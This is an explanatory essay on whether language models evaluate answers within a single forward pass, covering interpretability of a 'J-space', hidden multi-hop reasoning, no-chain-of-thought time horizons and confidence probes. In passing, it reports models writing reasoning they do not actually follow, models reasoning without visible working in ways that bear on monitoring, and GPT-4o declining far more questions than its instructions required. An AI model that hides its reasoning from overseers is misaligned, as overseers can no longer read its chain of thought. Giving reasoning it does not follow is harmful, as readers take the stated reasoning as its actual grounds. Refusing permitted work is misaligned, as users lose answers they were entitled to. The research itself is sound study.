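In the full experiment, Gurnee and colleagues tested countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions for each category. The swap made the expected new answer the model's first choice in 76 of 192 trials, about 40 per cent. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101 trials, about 53 per cent. Most failures occurred when the original concept had been only weakly active in the lens.

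The method worked best for countries and worst for number words, which makes it harder to apply to Fermat's theorem. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may calculate with small whole numbers outside the J-space, or may represent them along directions that don't match the vectors for words such as "three". In either case, if the lens showed no numbers while the model answered a question about the theorem, that would be only weak evidence that the model wasn't representing any.

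### Information that works without its name

A native speaker of English can put an adjective in the right place without knowing the word "adjective". Gurnee and colleagues found something similar in Sonnet 4.5. They gave it a passage that had to continue with an adjective. When they asked it to predict the next word, it chose "unacceptable", but no word for adjectives appeared among the top readings of the lens. When they asked what part of speech would come next, the model answered correctly, and such words appeared at three positions in the same passage. They found the same pattern with the past tense.

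They also tested this with line length. To continue a passage with regular line breaks, a model has to track how many characters each line contains. In one passage, the lens showed no numbers while the model did this, and swapping any number in the forties for the corresponding number in the sixties didn't change where the model broke the line. When asked how long the line was, the model answered "46", and numbers appeared in the lens at twenty positions. The same swap changed this answer to "65". When asked for the first letter of the number, it answered "F", which the swap changed to "S". Results for eleven passages followed the same pattern.

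In another test, the model read passages in a language that the text never named, such as Spanish. The word "Spanish" was in the J-space throughout, and it appeared in the lens about equally often whatever the task. Swapping it for "French" changed the model's answer when it had to name the language, and changed the author it gave from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when the model only had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

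So a model can use information that isn't in the J-space, and the J-space can contain information that the model isn't using for the task. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the J-space matters when a model has to report something or put it to a new use, and that well-practised processing mostly bypasses it. They say they can't predict which of these a given task will involve.

### What the model can do without its J-space

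If an immediate answer is a well-practised response, it should survive when researchers suppress the J-space. To test this kind of prediction, Gurnee and colleagues removed the state's components along the ten most active J-lens vectors at each token position. They spared any word already among the ten most likely outputs, so that the model could still produce the output it was about to give. They did this over narrower or wider bands of layers on fourteen tasks.

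Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as before on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, even under the heaviest ablation. It could still find answers in a passage, judge whether a review was positive and tell whether a sentence was grammatical. It did much worse than Haiku 4.5, a smaller model whose J-space was intact, on several other tasks, including translation, summaries, analogies and writing sonnets. Its accuracy dropped to near zero on questions that required chaining facts together without writing anything down.

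According to Anthropic's summary, recalling simple facts doesn't involve the J-space. The MMLU result supports this, but the ablated Sonnet fell below Haiku on TriviaQA. MMLU is multiple-choice, so the model only has to recognise the right answer, whereas TriviaQA's general-knowledge questions require it to produce one. Trivia questions also often describe their subject instead of naming it, so the model has to identify the subject first. It would be more accurate to conclude that the ablated model can still choose a known answer but often can't produce one.

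"Is Fermat's Last Theorem false?" has only two possible answers, so it is more like the exam. The model would probably still answer "No", although Gurnee and colleagues didn't test this question.

Swapping "France" for "China" in the J-space changes the model's answer to Beijing, even though the model can recall simple facts without its J-space. This may be because a swap adds something to the J-space, while an ablation only removes things. Suppose the model can get to "Paris" both through the J-space and through a direct link from the words "capital of France". If "France" were removed from the J-space, the direct link would still supply the answer, but adding a strong "China" might override it. If so, the swap shows that the J-space can control the answer, but not that the answer normally depends on it.

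The ablation may also be incomplete. Nanda points out that J-lens vectors only roughly approximate the directions the model uses, so ablating one removes only a fraction of the concept. What remains of "France" may be enough to answer an easy question but not a hard one. That would produce the same results even if both questions used the J-space.

### Two explanations of a recalled answer

If the model still says "No" about Fermat's theorem after a thorough ablation, it might be answering without understanding, so that the name and the word "false" lead straight to "No" and nothing in the pass represents powers or whole numbers. Or it might represent the theorem's content outside the J-space and bring it into the J-space only when a task requires it, as it does with the length of a line.

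The line-length experiment shows that such on-demand loading happens. People also process meaning they can't report. Dehaene and Naccache, in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, compare the J-space to the global workspace that they believe exists in the human brain. In their theory, specialised processes in the brain mostly work separately and unconsciously, and we become conscious of a piece of information when the brain makes it available to all of them. In an experiment they and others published in 1998, people had to judge whether a number was larger or smaller than 5. Just before that number appeared, another flashed too briefly for them to see. They answered faster when the hidden number was on the same side of 5 as the visible one, so they had processed the hidden number's meaning.

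It would therefore be a mistake to infer that a model represents no meaning whenever the lens shows none. (Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models have experiences, and nothing here depends on it.)

However, a model continuing a text uses the line length only to decide where to break the line. A grasp of Fermat's theorem has to serve many purposes, and Gurnee and colleagues found that models rely on the J-space for flexible uses of that kind. They also found that sparse autoencoder features outside the J-space were mostly about syntax and bookkeeping. These findings make it less likely, though not impossible, that a full representation of the theorem is active outside the J-space while the model answers "No".

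If the model loads the content only when someone asks for it, it wasn't using that content before. Nanda's account of "Michael Jordan" suggests another possibility, that the model loads the content earlier but may not use it to answer. A model may retrieve much of what it knows about Fermat's theorem as soon as it reads the theorem's name, including that it concerns powers, because any of this could be useful later. The content would then be present during the pass, but the "No" might draw only on the fact that mathematicians accept the theorem.

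Following a suggestion by Dehaene and Naccache, Anthropic's team gave a model a passage about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, which implies France without naming it. The model then had to name either that country or a different one. When the team removed the "France" vector from the early part of the layers where the J-space is active, the model could still name France almost as well as before, but it failed to avoid France about five times as often. So the model needed the concept there to hold back the obvious answer but could give that answer without it.

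The simplest explanation of this evidence is that the model probably doesn't need the content of the theorem to produce the bare "No". The model could still understand the theorem, just as Ben can when he answers while looking for his keys. But this explanation weakens Owain Evans's suggestion that a model answering at once has some understanding of what it asserts, if he means that the model uses that understanding to answer.

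### How far to trust the lens

The J-lens can name only concepts that are single tokens. "Prompt injection" shows up as "prompt" and "injection", and a reader has to guess that they belong together. "Fermat's Last Theorem" would be split in the same way. The lens also lists words without the relations between them, so even a list of all the right concepts wouldn't show that the model had combined them into Fermat's theorem. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge both limits, and add that some readings make no sense to them.

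In the invited reviews, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, distinguish the J-space from whatever it approximates. The model might have a single representation for "sheepdog", and separate ones for a dog that bites and a dog that someone bites. The J-space can't capture these properly because it is built from tokens. The reviewers find strong evidence that some representations are specially available for reasoning and report, but they aren't convinced that these form a single system. The first of these claims is enough for the question about "No", which depends only on whether the concepts in the theorem are available and in use.

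Nearly all the results come from Anthropic's own models, which outsiders can't examine in this way, so Nanda and two of his students tried the method on Qwen 3.6 27B, a smaller model that anyone can download. Swapping concepts had only a weak effect on what the model reported. They had moderate success with instructions to hold something in mind. They also reproduced the finding that English words in the lens can control an answer in another language, but not the results on arithmetic or planning rhymes. Nanda thinks their mistakes or the weaker model could explain the failures, and he still accepts that models store intermediate ideas in something like a working memory. But he expects the lens to miss some concepts and to show others that aren't there.

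The method takes little compute, and Anthropic has released its code, so researchers could test an open model on Fermat's theorem. They might ask, "Can two cubes of positive whole numbers add up to another cube?", to which the right answer is "No", and then replace "cube" with "square" in the J-space. If the model's answer depends on the concept of a cube, the replacement should change it to "Yes", because 3² + 4² = 5². They could do the same with the question "Is Fermat's Last Theorem false?", which doesn't mention cubes. If the model answers this second question from the theorem's reputation alone, the replacement should make no difference.

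Even if the model changed its answer to the question about cubes from "No" to "Yes", it might just be recalling a different answer, as it does when it gives Beijing instead of Paris, since many texts state that two squares can add up to a square.

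## How much a model can evaluate before it writes anything

When a model answers "No" to the question of whether Fermat's Last Theorem is false, it has had only one forward pass to check anything. Evans assumed that models usually give such answers without evaluating them, but he listed three ways a model might evaluate a claim without writing. It might judge by intuition, as experts sometimes do. It might reason within the forward pass, or it might have worked out the answer during training by combining facts from different documents. With a theorem, it might also check a proof.

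Evans thought in 2024 that models could do little reasoning within a forward pass, before writing anything. His example was the question "Was President Eisenhower born before George Orwell?" People rarely compare these two men, so a model has probably never read the answer. It has to recall that Eisenhower was born in 1890 and Orwell in 1903, then compare the years. GPT-4 struggled with such questions when the birth years were close. When they were far apart, it may have answered correctly from a vague sense that one person belonged to an older generation, without comparing exact years.

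### Two facts in the right order

A model can look up two birth years at the same time, but it needs two consecutive steps, called hops, to answer "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" It has to retrieve Tesla's age at death before it can look up the element. Nikola Tesla was born in July 1856 and died in January 1943, aged 86, and element 86 is radon.

Suppose a model is asked which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age when he died. To work out the answer in a single forward pass, it has to retrieve his age, 86, before it reaches the layer that matches atomic numbers to elements. This works if layer 10 supplies the age and layer 20 supplies the element, radon. If the order is reversed, the model retrieves 86 too late to use it in that pass. If the model first writes "Tesla died at 86", its next pass can use that sentence from the first layer onward.

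A correct answer doesn't prove that the model made both hops. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. She was born in 1984, when Los Angeles hosted the Games. But she is American, so her name often appears near "United States" in text, and "United States" is also a common answer to questions about countries. A model could therefore answer correctly without knowing her birth year or anything about the Olympics.

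To exclude such shortcuts, Yang and colleagues kept only questions whose subject and answer never appeared together in a collection of 4.8 billion documents. They also dropped questions that a model could guess from part of the wording. They tested 41 models, counting only questions for which a model knew both separate facts. The best models answered about 80 per cent of questions correctly when a country linked the two facts, as in a question about the national anthem of the country where a certain university is, but only about 5 per cent when the link was a year. Writing out the reasoning raised the scores and made them much more even.

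Only 166 of the 7,232 test questions have a country as the intermediate answer, while 6,975 have a year, so the figure for countries comes from a small sample. Perhaps a model retrieves a university's country as soon as it reads the name, just as it retrieves "basketball" at "Michael Jordan", and so makes the first hop before it has read the whole question. It would be less likely to retrieve a birth year this way.

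Companies rarely publish their training text, so nobody can filter out every shortcut in this way. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) made up the facts instead. They trained four models, including GPT-4o, on statements such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", with 30 phrasings of each. For 450 of the 693 invented couples, the training also included the two-hop question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", to give the models practice. On the other 243 couples, the models recalled both facts almost perfectly and answered the two-hop question well when they could write out their reasoning, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer at once.

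The order of the layers can't be the whole explanation. If models stored facts in random layers, the order would be right about half the time, so accuracy would be at least about 50 per cent. Balesni and colleagues also made Llama 3 8B store the marriages in lower layers than the birthplaces, and it still failed. They suspect the model learns "Hay" in one form, as the answer to a question about Russ, and needs it in a different form to look up where Hay was born.

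The models did better when one of the two facts was real. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala, for instance, and asked who created that language. The model knew more than 99 per cent of the invented facts and about 65 per cent of the real ones. If it had always combined the facts it knew, it would have answered about 65 per cent of the questions correctly, but it answered about 20 per cent correctly. That is still well above chance, and no shortcut can explain it, because nobody had written about these people before.

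So a small model can sometimes work out a new claim in a single pass. This counts as evaluating the conclusion, but the model accepts both premises without checking them, much as David trusts Wiles.

### Longer chains

In January 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, tested newer models on questions that combine real facts in ways unlikely to appear in any text, such as who won a prize in a year that depends on an element's atomic number. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60 per cent of two-hop questions and 34 per cent of three-hop questions, compared with about 10 and 4 per cent for GPT-4. Guessing the most common answer would be right less than 5 per cent of the time. No model did much better than chance on four-hop questions.

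Google doesn't let users switch off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning, so Greenblatt wrote the start of the model's reply and marked the answer wrong if the model returned any reasoning. He thinks there is a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned without showing it, which would make these scores too high.

The scores also depended on adding the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question. Without them, Gemini got 46 per cent on two hops and 18 per cent on three. Each extra token gives the model another position at which to compute, so it may get more attempts at retrieving a fact, even though the added numbers contain no information about the answer and don't give the model more layers.

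Recalling facts in the middle of a chain seems to be harder than following the chain. When Greenblatt put the necessary facts into the prompt as tables and repeated the whole prompt, Claude Opus 4.5 answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly and more than three-quarters of the four-hop ones.

It also helps if the model can retrieve the facts side by side. Opus 4.5 was right in all 128 attempts when asked for the sum of uranium's atomic number and the age at which Euler died. But it failed all 128 times when it had to add the number of faces on a cube to Euler's age and then name the element with that atomic number. Gemini 3 Pro got this second question right 80 per cent of the time with the extra numbers and 20 per cent of the time without them. (Chained questions were also the ones that Sonnet 4.5 could hardly answer at all without its J-space, which suggests that the intermediate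 answers do pass through it.)

### Measuring immediate answers in human minutes

Counting hops works for trivia but not for a chess problem. Researchers therefore also estimate how long each task takes a person and fit a curve to the model's success rate:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ˢ)

Here t is the time a person needs, s determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the curve gives a success rate of 50 per cent.

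Redwood Research's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon*, also by Greenblatt, puts Opus 4.5's horizon at 3.5 minutes for maths problems it had to answer immediately, and finds that such horizons have doubled every nine months. For the human times, Opus 4.5 itself estimated how long a typical entrant in an American maths competition would take. *Think Fast*, a paper from June 2026, covered many more kinds of task and estimated a horizon of about 3 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with an uncertainty range of under a minute to just over an hour. Its median forecast was that horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

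OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra three months later. Greenblatt wrote, in a post quoted by Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026), that it seemed able to solve hard competition problems "entirely in its head". *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports its results on the *Think Fast* tests, where it had to give its answer as the very first token on most of them. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

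| Test | GPT-5.5 | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 39 | 77 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 64 | 89 |
| Abstract visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 1 | 55 |
| Chess puzzles | 34 | 78 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |
| KenKen (a number puzzle) | 3 | 15 |

The two models received somewhat different instructions, and Astra had one attempt at each question while GPT-5.5 had eight. These differences seem unlikely to explain gaps as large as those in maths and chess.

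These scores are harder to turn into a time, because Astra got at least 98 per cent on ten of the tests and the set has few long tasks. Fitting the curve to the tests with short answers gives a horizon h of 150 minutes and a very flat slope s of 0.276. On this curve, Astra would succeed at 80 per cent of one-minute tasks and 41 per cent of ten-hour tasks, though nobody has measured anything like the second figure.

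The post therefore adds ten imaginary tests, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumes that Astra would fail all of them. This lowers the horizon to about 19 minutes and the success rate on ten-hour tasks to 13 per cent. If the tests that Astra had almost perfected are left out instead, the horizon is 9 minutes. The post's best guess is 15 to 40 minutes, and the UK AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes on maths alone.

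One reader objected to the imaginary failures because Astra might well succeed at some tasks of two to four hours, and the objection seems right. The estimate of 19 minutes depends heavily on results that the researchers made up, even if their guess was reasonable. The task length at which Astra succeeds 80 per cent of the time is less sensitive to these results, and is between one and two minutes with or without them. Averages also hide large differences between tasks. The horizon is about 15 seconds on KenKen and more than an hour on some other tests.

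### Whether repeated layers explain the improvement

Rohan Subramani suspected at first that Astra had seen the test problems in training. He wrote 24 new prompts, most of them chained questions, and ran each at least 20 times on Astra and on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was never worse than Sol. OpenAI's interface reported that neither model had used any hidden reasoning tokens.

One group of questions was about an inventor after whom a capital city's airport is named. The models had to name the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the inventor's surname. When the prompt named the capital, Astra was right every time and Sol 30 per cent of the time. When the prompt identified the capital only by its position on a named river, Astra's score fell to 70 per cent and Sol's to zero. Astra scored 62 per cent when it also had to identify the river from a city on it,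 and 20 per cent when it also had to identify that city from the name of a scientist born there.

Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops when some of the facts are rare, and Sol's at two or three. These figures come from only a few questions, and the last score of 20 per cent is four correct answers out of 20. But the steady decline is what one would expect if Astra was working through the steps, and would be strange if it had memorised the answers. Subramani thinks people who know the facts could answer these questions in under two minutes, so Astra's horizon of 15 to 40 minutes doesn't mean it can do whatever a person can do in that time.

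The improvement may come from recurrent depth, which means running the same layers more than once in a forward pass. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models are built, explains it with Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small model with 22 layers. After the last layer, its vectors go through all 22 again, so the model does 44 layers of computation with the weights of 22.

Looping could help with chained questions, such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. Suppose layer 15 supplies the age, 86, and layer 6 matches numbers to elements. An ordinary network has already passed layer 6 by the time it has the age, but a looped one runs layer 6 again after layer 15 and can turn 86 into radon. Subramani adds that a loop passes on the whole internal vector, whereas a model that writes out its reasoning has to compress each step into a token.

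Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) describes Astra as a looped model, but Raschka points out that OpenAI hasn't confirmed this. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has said only that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. That could mean the model runs its layers twice or that it has more layers. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* explains that looping adds only a limited number of steps for each token and does not build up an ever-growing hidden state over a whole text.

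Raschka thinks Astra probably uses looping, but that better training and data account for most of its performance. He also describes 2025 experiments in which looping barely changed the number of facts a network could store but improved its multi-step maths, which supports Subramani's explanation. But Balesni and colleagues found that storing two facts in the right order wasn't enough to make a model combine them, so running the earlier layers again might not be enough either. To settle the question, someone would have to train two versions of the same model, one with the loop and one without, and compare their immediate answers.

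### Intuition that comes from practice

A strong chess player often sees the best move without calculating. She may be unable to give her reasons, but her judgement depends on the position, so she isn't just repeating what somebody told her. Evans notes that people acquire such intuitions through long practice of slow, explicit reasoning.

Models can acquire something similar through distillation, in which developers train a fast process on the results of a slower one. For example, a model might solve thousands of problems by writing out its reasoning, then train on only the problems and answers. Balesni and colleagues mention a gradual version for arithmetic, where researchers removed the written steps a few at a time until the model could manage with only a small fraction of them. Evans predicted in 2024 that distillation would make models' immediate judgements more useful within a few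 years.

Astra's scores in science and chess are consistent with that prediction, but they don't show that distillation was the cause, or even that the model used intuition. It could have calculated a few chess moves ahead within the forward pass, and some of the science questions, which have been public since 2023, could have been in its training data.

Intuition is also weak evidence for a claim about all numbers. Euler knew numbers better than almost anyone, and his conjecture about fourth and fifth powers was false. A mathematician in 1990 could reasonably have had a strong intuition that Fermat's Last Theorem was true, and a model might have the same intuition for equally good reasons, but neither would have proved it.

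### Conclusions that a model reaches in training

Evans suggests that when the premises of an argument are scattered across a model's training text, the model might derive the conclusion while finding a compact way to store the premises. If someone later asked about the conclusion, the model would only have to recall it. The answer would look just like hearsay, even though the model had derived it from evidence.

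Training can produce more than a list of facts, as it did in the small network that learnt to add on a circle of 113 places. But Evans doubted that a model could answer a complex scientific question this way, because models trained on "A is B" did not infer "B is A". Berglund and colleagues found this in 2023 with their invented composer, Uriah Hawthorne. According to Balesni and colleagues, other studies have found the same failure with facts that models learnt in pretraining, so it isn't just a side effect of teaching a finished model something new.

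Balesni and colleagues found one condition in which Llama 3 8B could sometimes name the birthplace of Russ's spouse without writing anything first. In that condition, the two facts about Russ and Hay always appeared in the same training document. The researchers think training linked "Russ" directly to "Showing" because "Showing" came soon after "Russ" in the text. If they are right, the model didn't have to combine the facts itself, because whoever wrote the document had already put them side by side. The resulting link would be much like the one between Scarlett Johansson and the United States.

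A model has even less need to infer Fermat's Last Theorem in training, because texts that mention both Ribet's result and Wiles's nearly always state that the theorem follows from them.

### Reasoning that comes after the answer is fixed

Whether a model wrote a chain of thought isn't a reliable sign of whether it evaluated its answer, because it can write out a correct argument for an answer it would have given anyway. Balesni and colleagues cite several studies that support Evans's warning about models writing reasoning they don't follow.

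Comparing a model's scores with and without written steps shows when it needs them. The models that learnt about Russ and Hay did well when they wrote "The person Russ is married to, Hay, was born in Showing" and no better than chance when they had to answer at once, so the written step must have contributed to their correct answers. Astra, however, solves 97 per cent of the school maths problems in the GSM1k test without writing any steps first. If it writes a solution to one of them, it could probably have given the answer before writing the first line.

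Astra may still use what it writes, just as someone who can add in her head may rely on paper when she has some. Researchers can test this by changing a line of the model's reasoning and letting it continue. Suppose the problem asks how many eggs are left after five of the eggs in three boxes of twelve break, and the model has written "3 × 12 = 36". If researchers change this to "3 × 12 = 46" and the model then answers 41, it was using that line. If it still answers 31, it either got the answer another way or noticed the mistake.

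The same test would be informative for Fermat's Last Theorem. Asked to think before answering, a model may write a good outline of the proof, from Frey's curve to Ribet and Wiles, and then say that the theorem is true. If someone changed the outline to say that Wiles had proved the opposite of his actual result about elliptic curves, the model would probably still give the same answer, because it would remember that the theorem is true. In that case, the original outline would not have been an evaluation of the theorem, even if every line was correct.

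### What a single pass could do with Fermat's theorem

A language model could plausibly check a proof in one pass. Theorists have proved that a network with a fixed number of layers can't solve certain problems without writing out intermediate work, because it can take only so many steps in sequence, however many it takes in parallel. Balesni and colleagues note that it isn't clear how much this limits large models in practice. Finding a proof usually means taking one step after another, but when a proof is written out in full, each line only has to follow from earlier ones, so a checker can look at all the lines at once.

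It seems quite possible for a model to evaluate a short proof in the prompt before it writes anything. Carla's argument against 1782¹² + 1841¹² = 1922¹² needs only a few facts about odd and even numbers, which a model could check in parallel. Wiles's proof is much harder to evaluate because mathematicians leave out steps that they expect experts to fill in, and each missing step may need its own chain of reasoning. Nick Katz spent two months on one of the proof's six parts. At eight hours a day and five days a week, that is roughly 500 times as long as the upper end of the estimate for Astra. The formal proof leaves nothing out, but its first version had 13 million lines.

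The question "Is Fermat's Last Theorem false?" doesn't include a proof, so to evaluate its answer, a model would have to recall the whole proof and check it before producing its first token. The results on hops and time horizons give no reason to think any model can do this. Evans is therefore almost certainly still right that the "No" is unevaluated, even for Astra.

An immediate answer can be based on an earlier evaluation. If someone asks Esther whether the theorem is true, she will say "yes" without going through the proof again, because she remembers having followed it. A model could be in a similar position if developers had trained it on its own successful attempts to check the proof. The copies of Claude that wrote the first formal proof did a great deal of written work, with a program checking each step. Another copy wouldn't remember that work unless it had been trained on it. Without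 that training, it would be relying on their work as David relies on Wiles's.

Single equations are a more realistic test of what a model can evaluate at once, but Fermat's own equation is a poor choice. Every equation of that form with positive whole numbers and an exponent above 2 is false, so a model that remembers the theorem can reject them all without calculating. Adding a third cube on the left avoids this problem, because the theorem no longer applies. For example,

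7³ + 42³ + 56³ = 63³

is true, since both sides equal 250,047. Changing the 7 to a 9 makes the left-hand side too large by 386. If a model could tell many such pairs apart on its first token, with numbers that nobody is likely to have written down before, memory of the theorem couldn't explain its success.

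## Whether a model's internal states record how likely it is to be right

A model that answers "No" to the question about Fermat's theorem can't have checked the proof, but something in its forward pass might still indicate that the answer is reliable. People sometimes have a state like this. If someone asks David who helped Wiles repair the proof, he may be unable to recall the name but still be sure, perhaps correctly, that he knows it and would recognise it.

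Psychologists call the sense that you know an answer you can't recall the "feeling of knowing." In 1965 J. T. Hart asked people general-knowledge questions and, when they couldn't answer, asked whether they felt they knew the answer. He then gave them the same questions as multiple choice. They chose correctly more often on the questions they had felt they knew.

But the feeling can come from familiarity with the question, without any memory of the answer. In 1992 Lynne Reder and Frank Ritter had people practise unfamiliar arithmetic problems and decide, in under a second, whether to recall each answer or work it out. Sometimes they kept the numbers from a practised problem and changed the operation, as if 23 × 27 had become 23 + 27. People often chose to recall the answer to the new problem because the numbers were familiar, although they had never worked it out.

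In the 2022 paper *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic raised the same issue for language models. They found that their models could estimate fairly well whether their answers to multiple-choice questions were right. They also trained models to predict from a question alone whether they would answer it correctly, but this worked less well on new kinds of task. Later researchers have looked for this information in models' internal states, and they face Reder and Ritter's problem of telling knowledge from familiarity.

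### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

These studies mostly report AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose three right answers score 9, 6 and 4, and two wrong ones score 7 and 3. The right answer scores higher in four of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 4/6, or about 0.67. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking gives 1.

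AUROC measures whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones, which calibration does not measure. The speaker who put 81 per cent on every answer had no calibration error, but her AUROC would be 0.5, since every pair is a tie and ties count as half. Conversely, a model that puts 99 per cent on its right answers and 98 per cent on its wrong ones has an AUROC of 1 but is badly calibrated.

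### A direction that predicts success

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They gave each model a trivia question, saved the residual stream at the question's last token, and only then let the model answer. Then they found a direction in the same way as for the simplest truth probes, by subtracting the average vector for questions that the model went on to get wrong (μ_false) from the average for those it got right (μ_true):

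w = μ_true − μ_false

The score of a new state h is how far it lies along this direction from the midpoint μ of the two averages:

score(h) = (h − μ)·w / ‖w‖

If each state had two numbers instead of thousands, the average might be (4, 2) for correct answers and (1, −2) for wrong ones. Then w is (3, 4), with length 5, and the midpoint is (2.5, 0). A state of (5, 1) differs from the midpoint by (2.5, 1), so it scores (2.5 × 3 + 1 × 4)/5 = 2.3, which puts it on the side of the correct answers.

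Unlike a truth probe, which reads a complete statement, this one reads only the question.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained the direction on trivia and then tested it on other kinds of question. They compared it with two alternatives. One was a classifier that never saw the model's internal state and predicted the model's success from the wording of the question. The other was the model's own stated confidence, from 0 to 100 per cent. These are the AUROC ranges across the six models:

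| Questions | Trivia direction | Wording alone | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| Simple sums | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| Maths word problems (GSM8K) | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

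On trivia, a classifier trained on the wording of the questions predicted whether the model would be right better than the internal direction did for five of the six models. Much of the information in the direction may therefore also be in the wording of those questions. But for cities and birth years, the direction did better in every model, so the internal state contains something that the classifier couldn't learn from the wording of trivia questions.

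Stated confidence often predicted whether an answer was right no better than chance. The exception was the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, whose stated confidence in simple sums had an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.84 for the direction.

The direction trained on trivia failed on word problems, classifying only about half of the answers correctly. A direction that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained on the word problems classified about two-thirds correctly, so the model's internal state does seem to contain some information about success in maths, but along a different direction. There may be little of this information for a probe to find if success depends on calculations that the model has hardly begun when it reaches the end of the question. Llama 3.3 70B solved only 36 per cent of the problems, which suggests that the models were answering without written working. Directions trained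 on their smaller sets of questions were also mostly at right angles to one another, so there may be no single direction for being about to answer correctly.

### Whether models act on their confidence

A probe can find information that a model never uses. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether confidence affects one particular decision, whether to answer at all. They turned 1,000 difficult factual questions into multiple-choice ones and used them in four phases:

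1. The models had to choose one of four options. The researchers recorded the probability each model gave its choice, and separately asked it to rate its confidence in that choice.
2. The models saw the same questions with a fifth option, which was not to answer.
3. The researchers steered one model, Gemma 3 27B, towards higher or lower confidence on 500 of the questions.
4. The models received an instruction to answer only if their confidence was above a certain threshold, which varied from 0 to 100 per cent.

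The raw probabilities were much too high. For GPT-4o, the researchers had to divide the scores by 4.1 before applying softmax. The same correction would lower the probability of the "No" about Fermat's theorem, with its scores of 5 and 2, from 95 to 68 per cent. This correction improves calibration but leaves the order of the answers unchanged, so it doesn't affect AUROC.

In the second phase, GPT-4o declined to answer 57 per cent of the questions. Its first-phase confidence was a far better predictor of which questions it would decline than their difficulty was. It was equally likely to answer or decline when that confidence was about 77 per cent.

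But declining questions raised GPT-4o's accuracy only slightly, from 64 per cent on all the questions to 69 per cent on those it answered. It answered 637 questions correctly in the first phase but only 300 in the second. Assuming its answers otherwise stayed the same, it declined nearly 340 questions that it would have got right, about 60 per cent of those it declined.

For the steering experiment, Kumaran and colleagues subtracted Gemma's average state on 25 low-confidence questions from its average on 25 high-confidence ones. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly, so the resulting vector represented a difference in confidence, not correctness. Gemma declined 28 per cent of questions without steering, 66.5 per cent when steered to the low-confidence extreme, and 7 per cent when steered to the high-confidence extreme.

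This shows that something in the vector controls the decision, but it may not be confidence in the answer. Kumaran and colleagues defined confidence here as the probability of the best answer minus the probability of declining, so their vector partly separates states in which the model was close to declining from states in which it wasn't. Adding the vector might just make the model less likely to decline, much as a direction for "answer Yes" would have passed Yu and colleagues' tests. Steering also raised the probability of the best real answer, but the probabilities of all the options must add up to 1, so we would expect this on either explanation.

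The fourth phase helps somewhat here, because the researchers changed only the instructions. The models declined more often as the threshold rose, and their confidence from the first phase still predicted which questions they declined. GPT-4o was far more cautious than its instructions required. It declined half the time when its confidence in an answer was 80 per cent and the threshold was only 46 per cent.

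There is good evidence that confidence influences what these models do, but how well it predicts whether they are right varies by model. GPT-4o's corrected probabilities predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.90. Gemma's gave only 0.62, and a probe on Gemma's internal state just before it answered gave 0.59.

### A signal before the options appear

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues probed for whether the model would be right, and found a signal as soon as it had read the question. Kumaran and colleagues also probed Gemma's state at the end of the question, before it had read the four options, but they were predicting how confident it would be in the option it chose, and they found almost nothing. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the probes were predicting different things.

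That confidence depends heavily on the options. One question in Kumaran and colleagues' set asks who received an engineering award named after Frank Rosenblatt in 2010, and the options include "Golden Gate" and Linus Pauling, a chemist who died in 1994. A model with no information about the award can rule out both. If the options had been four plausible engineers, its confidence would have been lower. A probe applied before the options appear could not detect this difference.

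This doesn't explain why Gemma's state still predicted correctness so poorly after the model had read the options. Lucky guesses are part of the reason, and Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues avoided multiple-choice questions because of them. Suppose a model knows 40 answers out of 100 and guesses the other 60, getting 15 of them right. A probe that perfectly detected which answers the model knew would rank all 40 above the 45 wrong answers, but it couldn't separate the 15 lucky guesses from the wrong answers. Its AUROC would be (40 + 15 × 0.5)/55, or about 0.86, so lucky guesses alone don't explain a score as low as 0.59.

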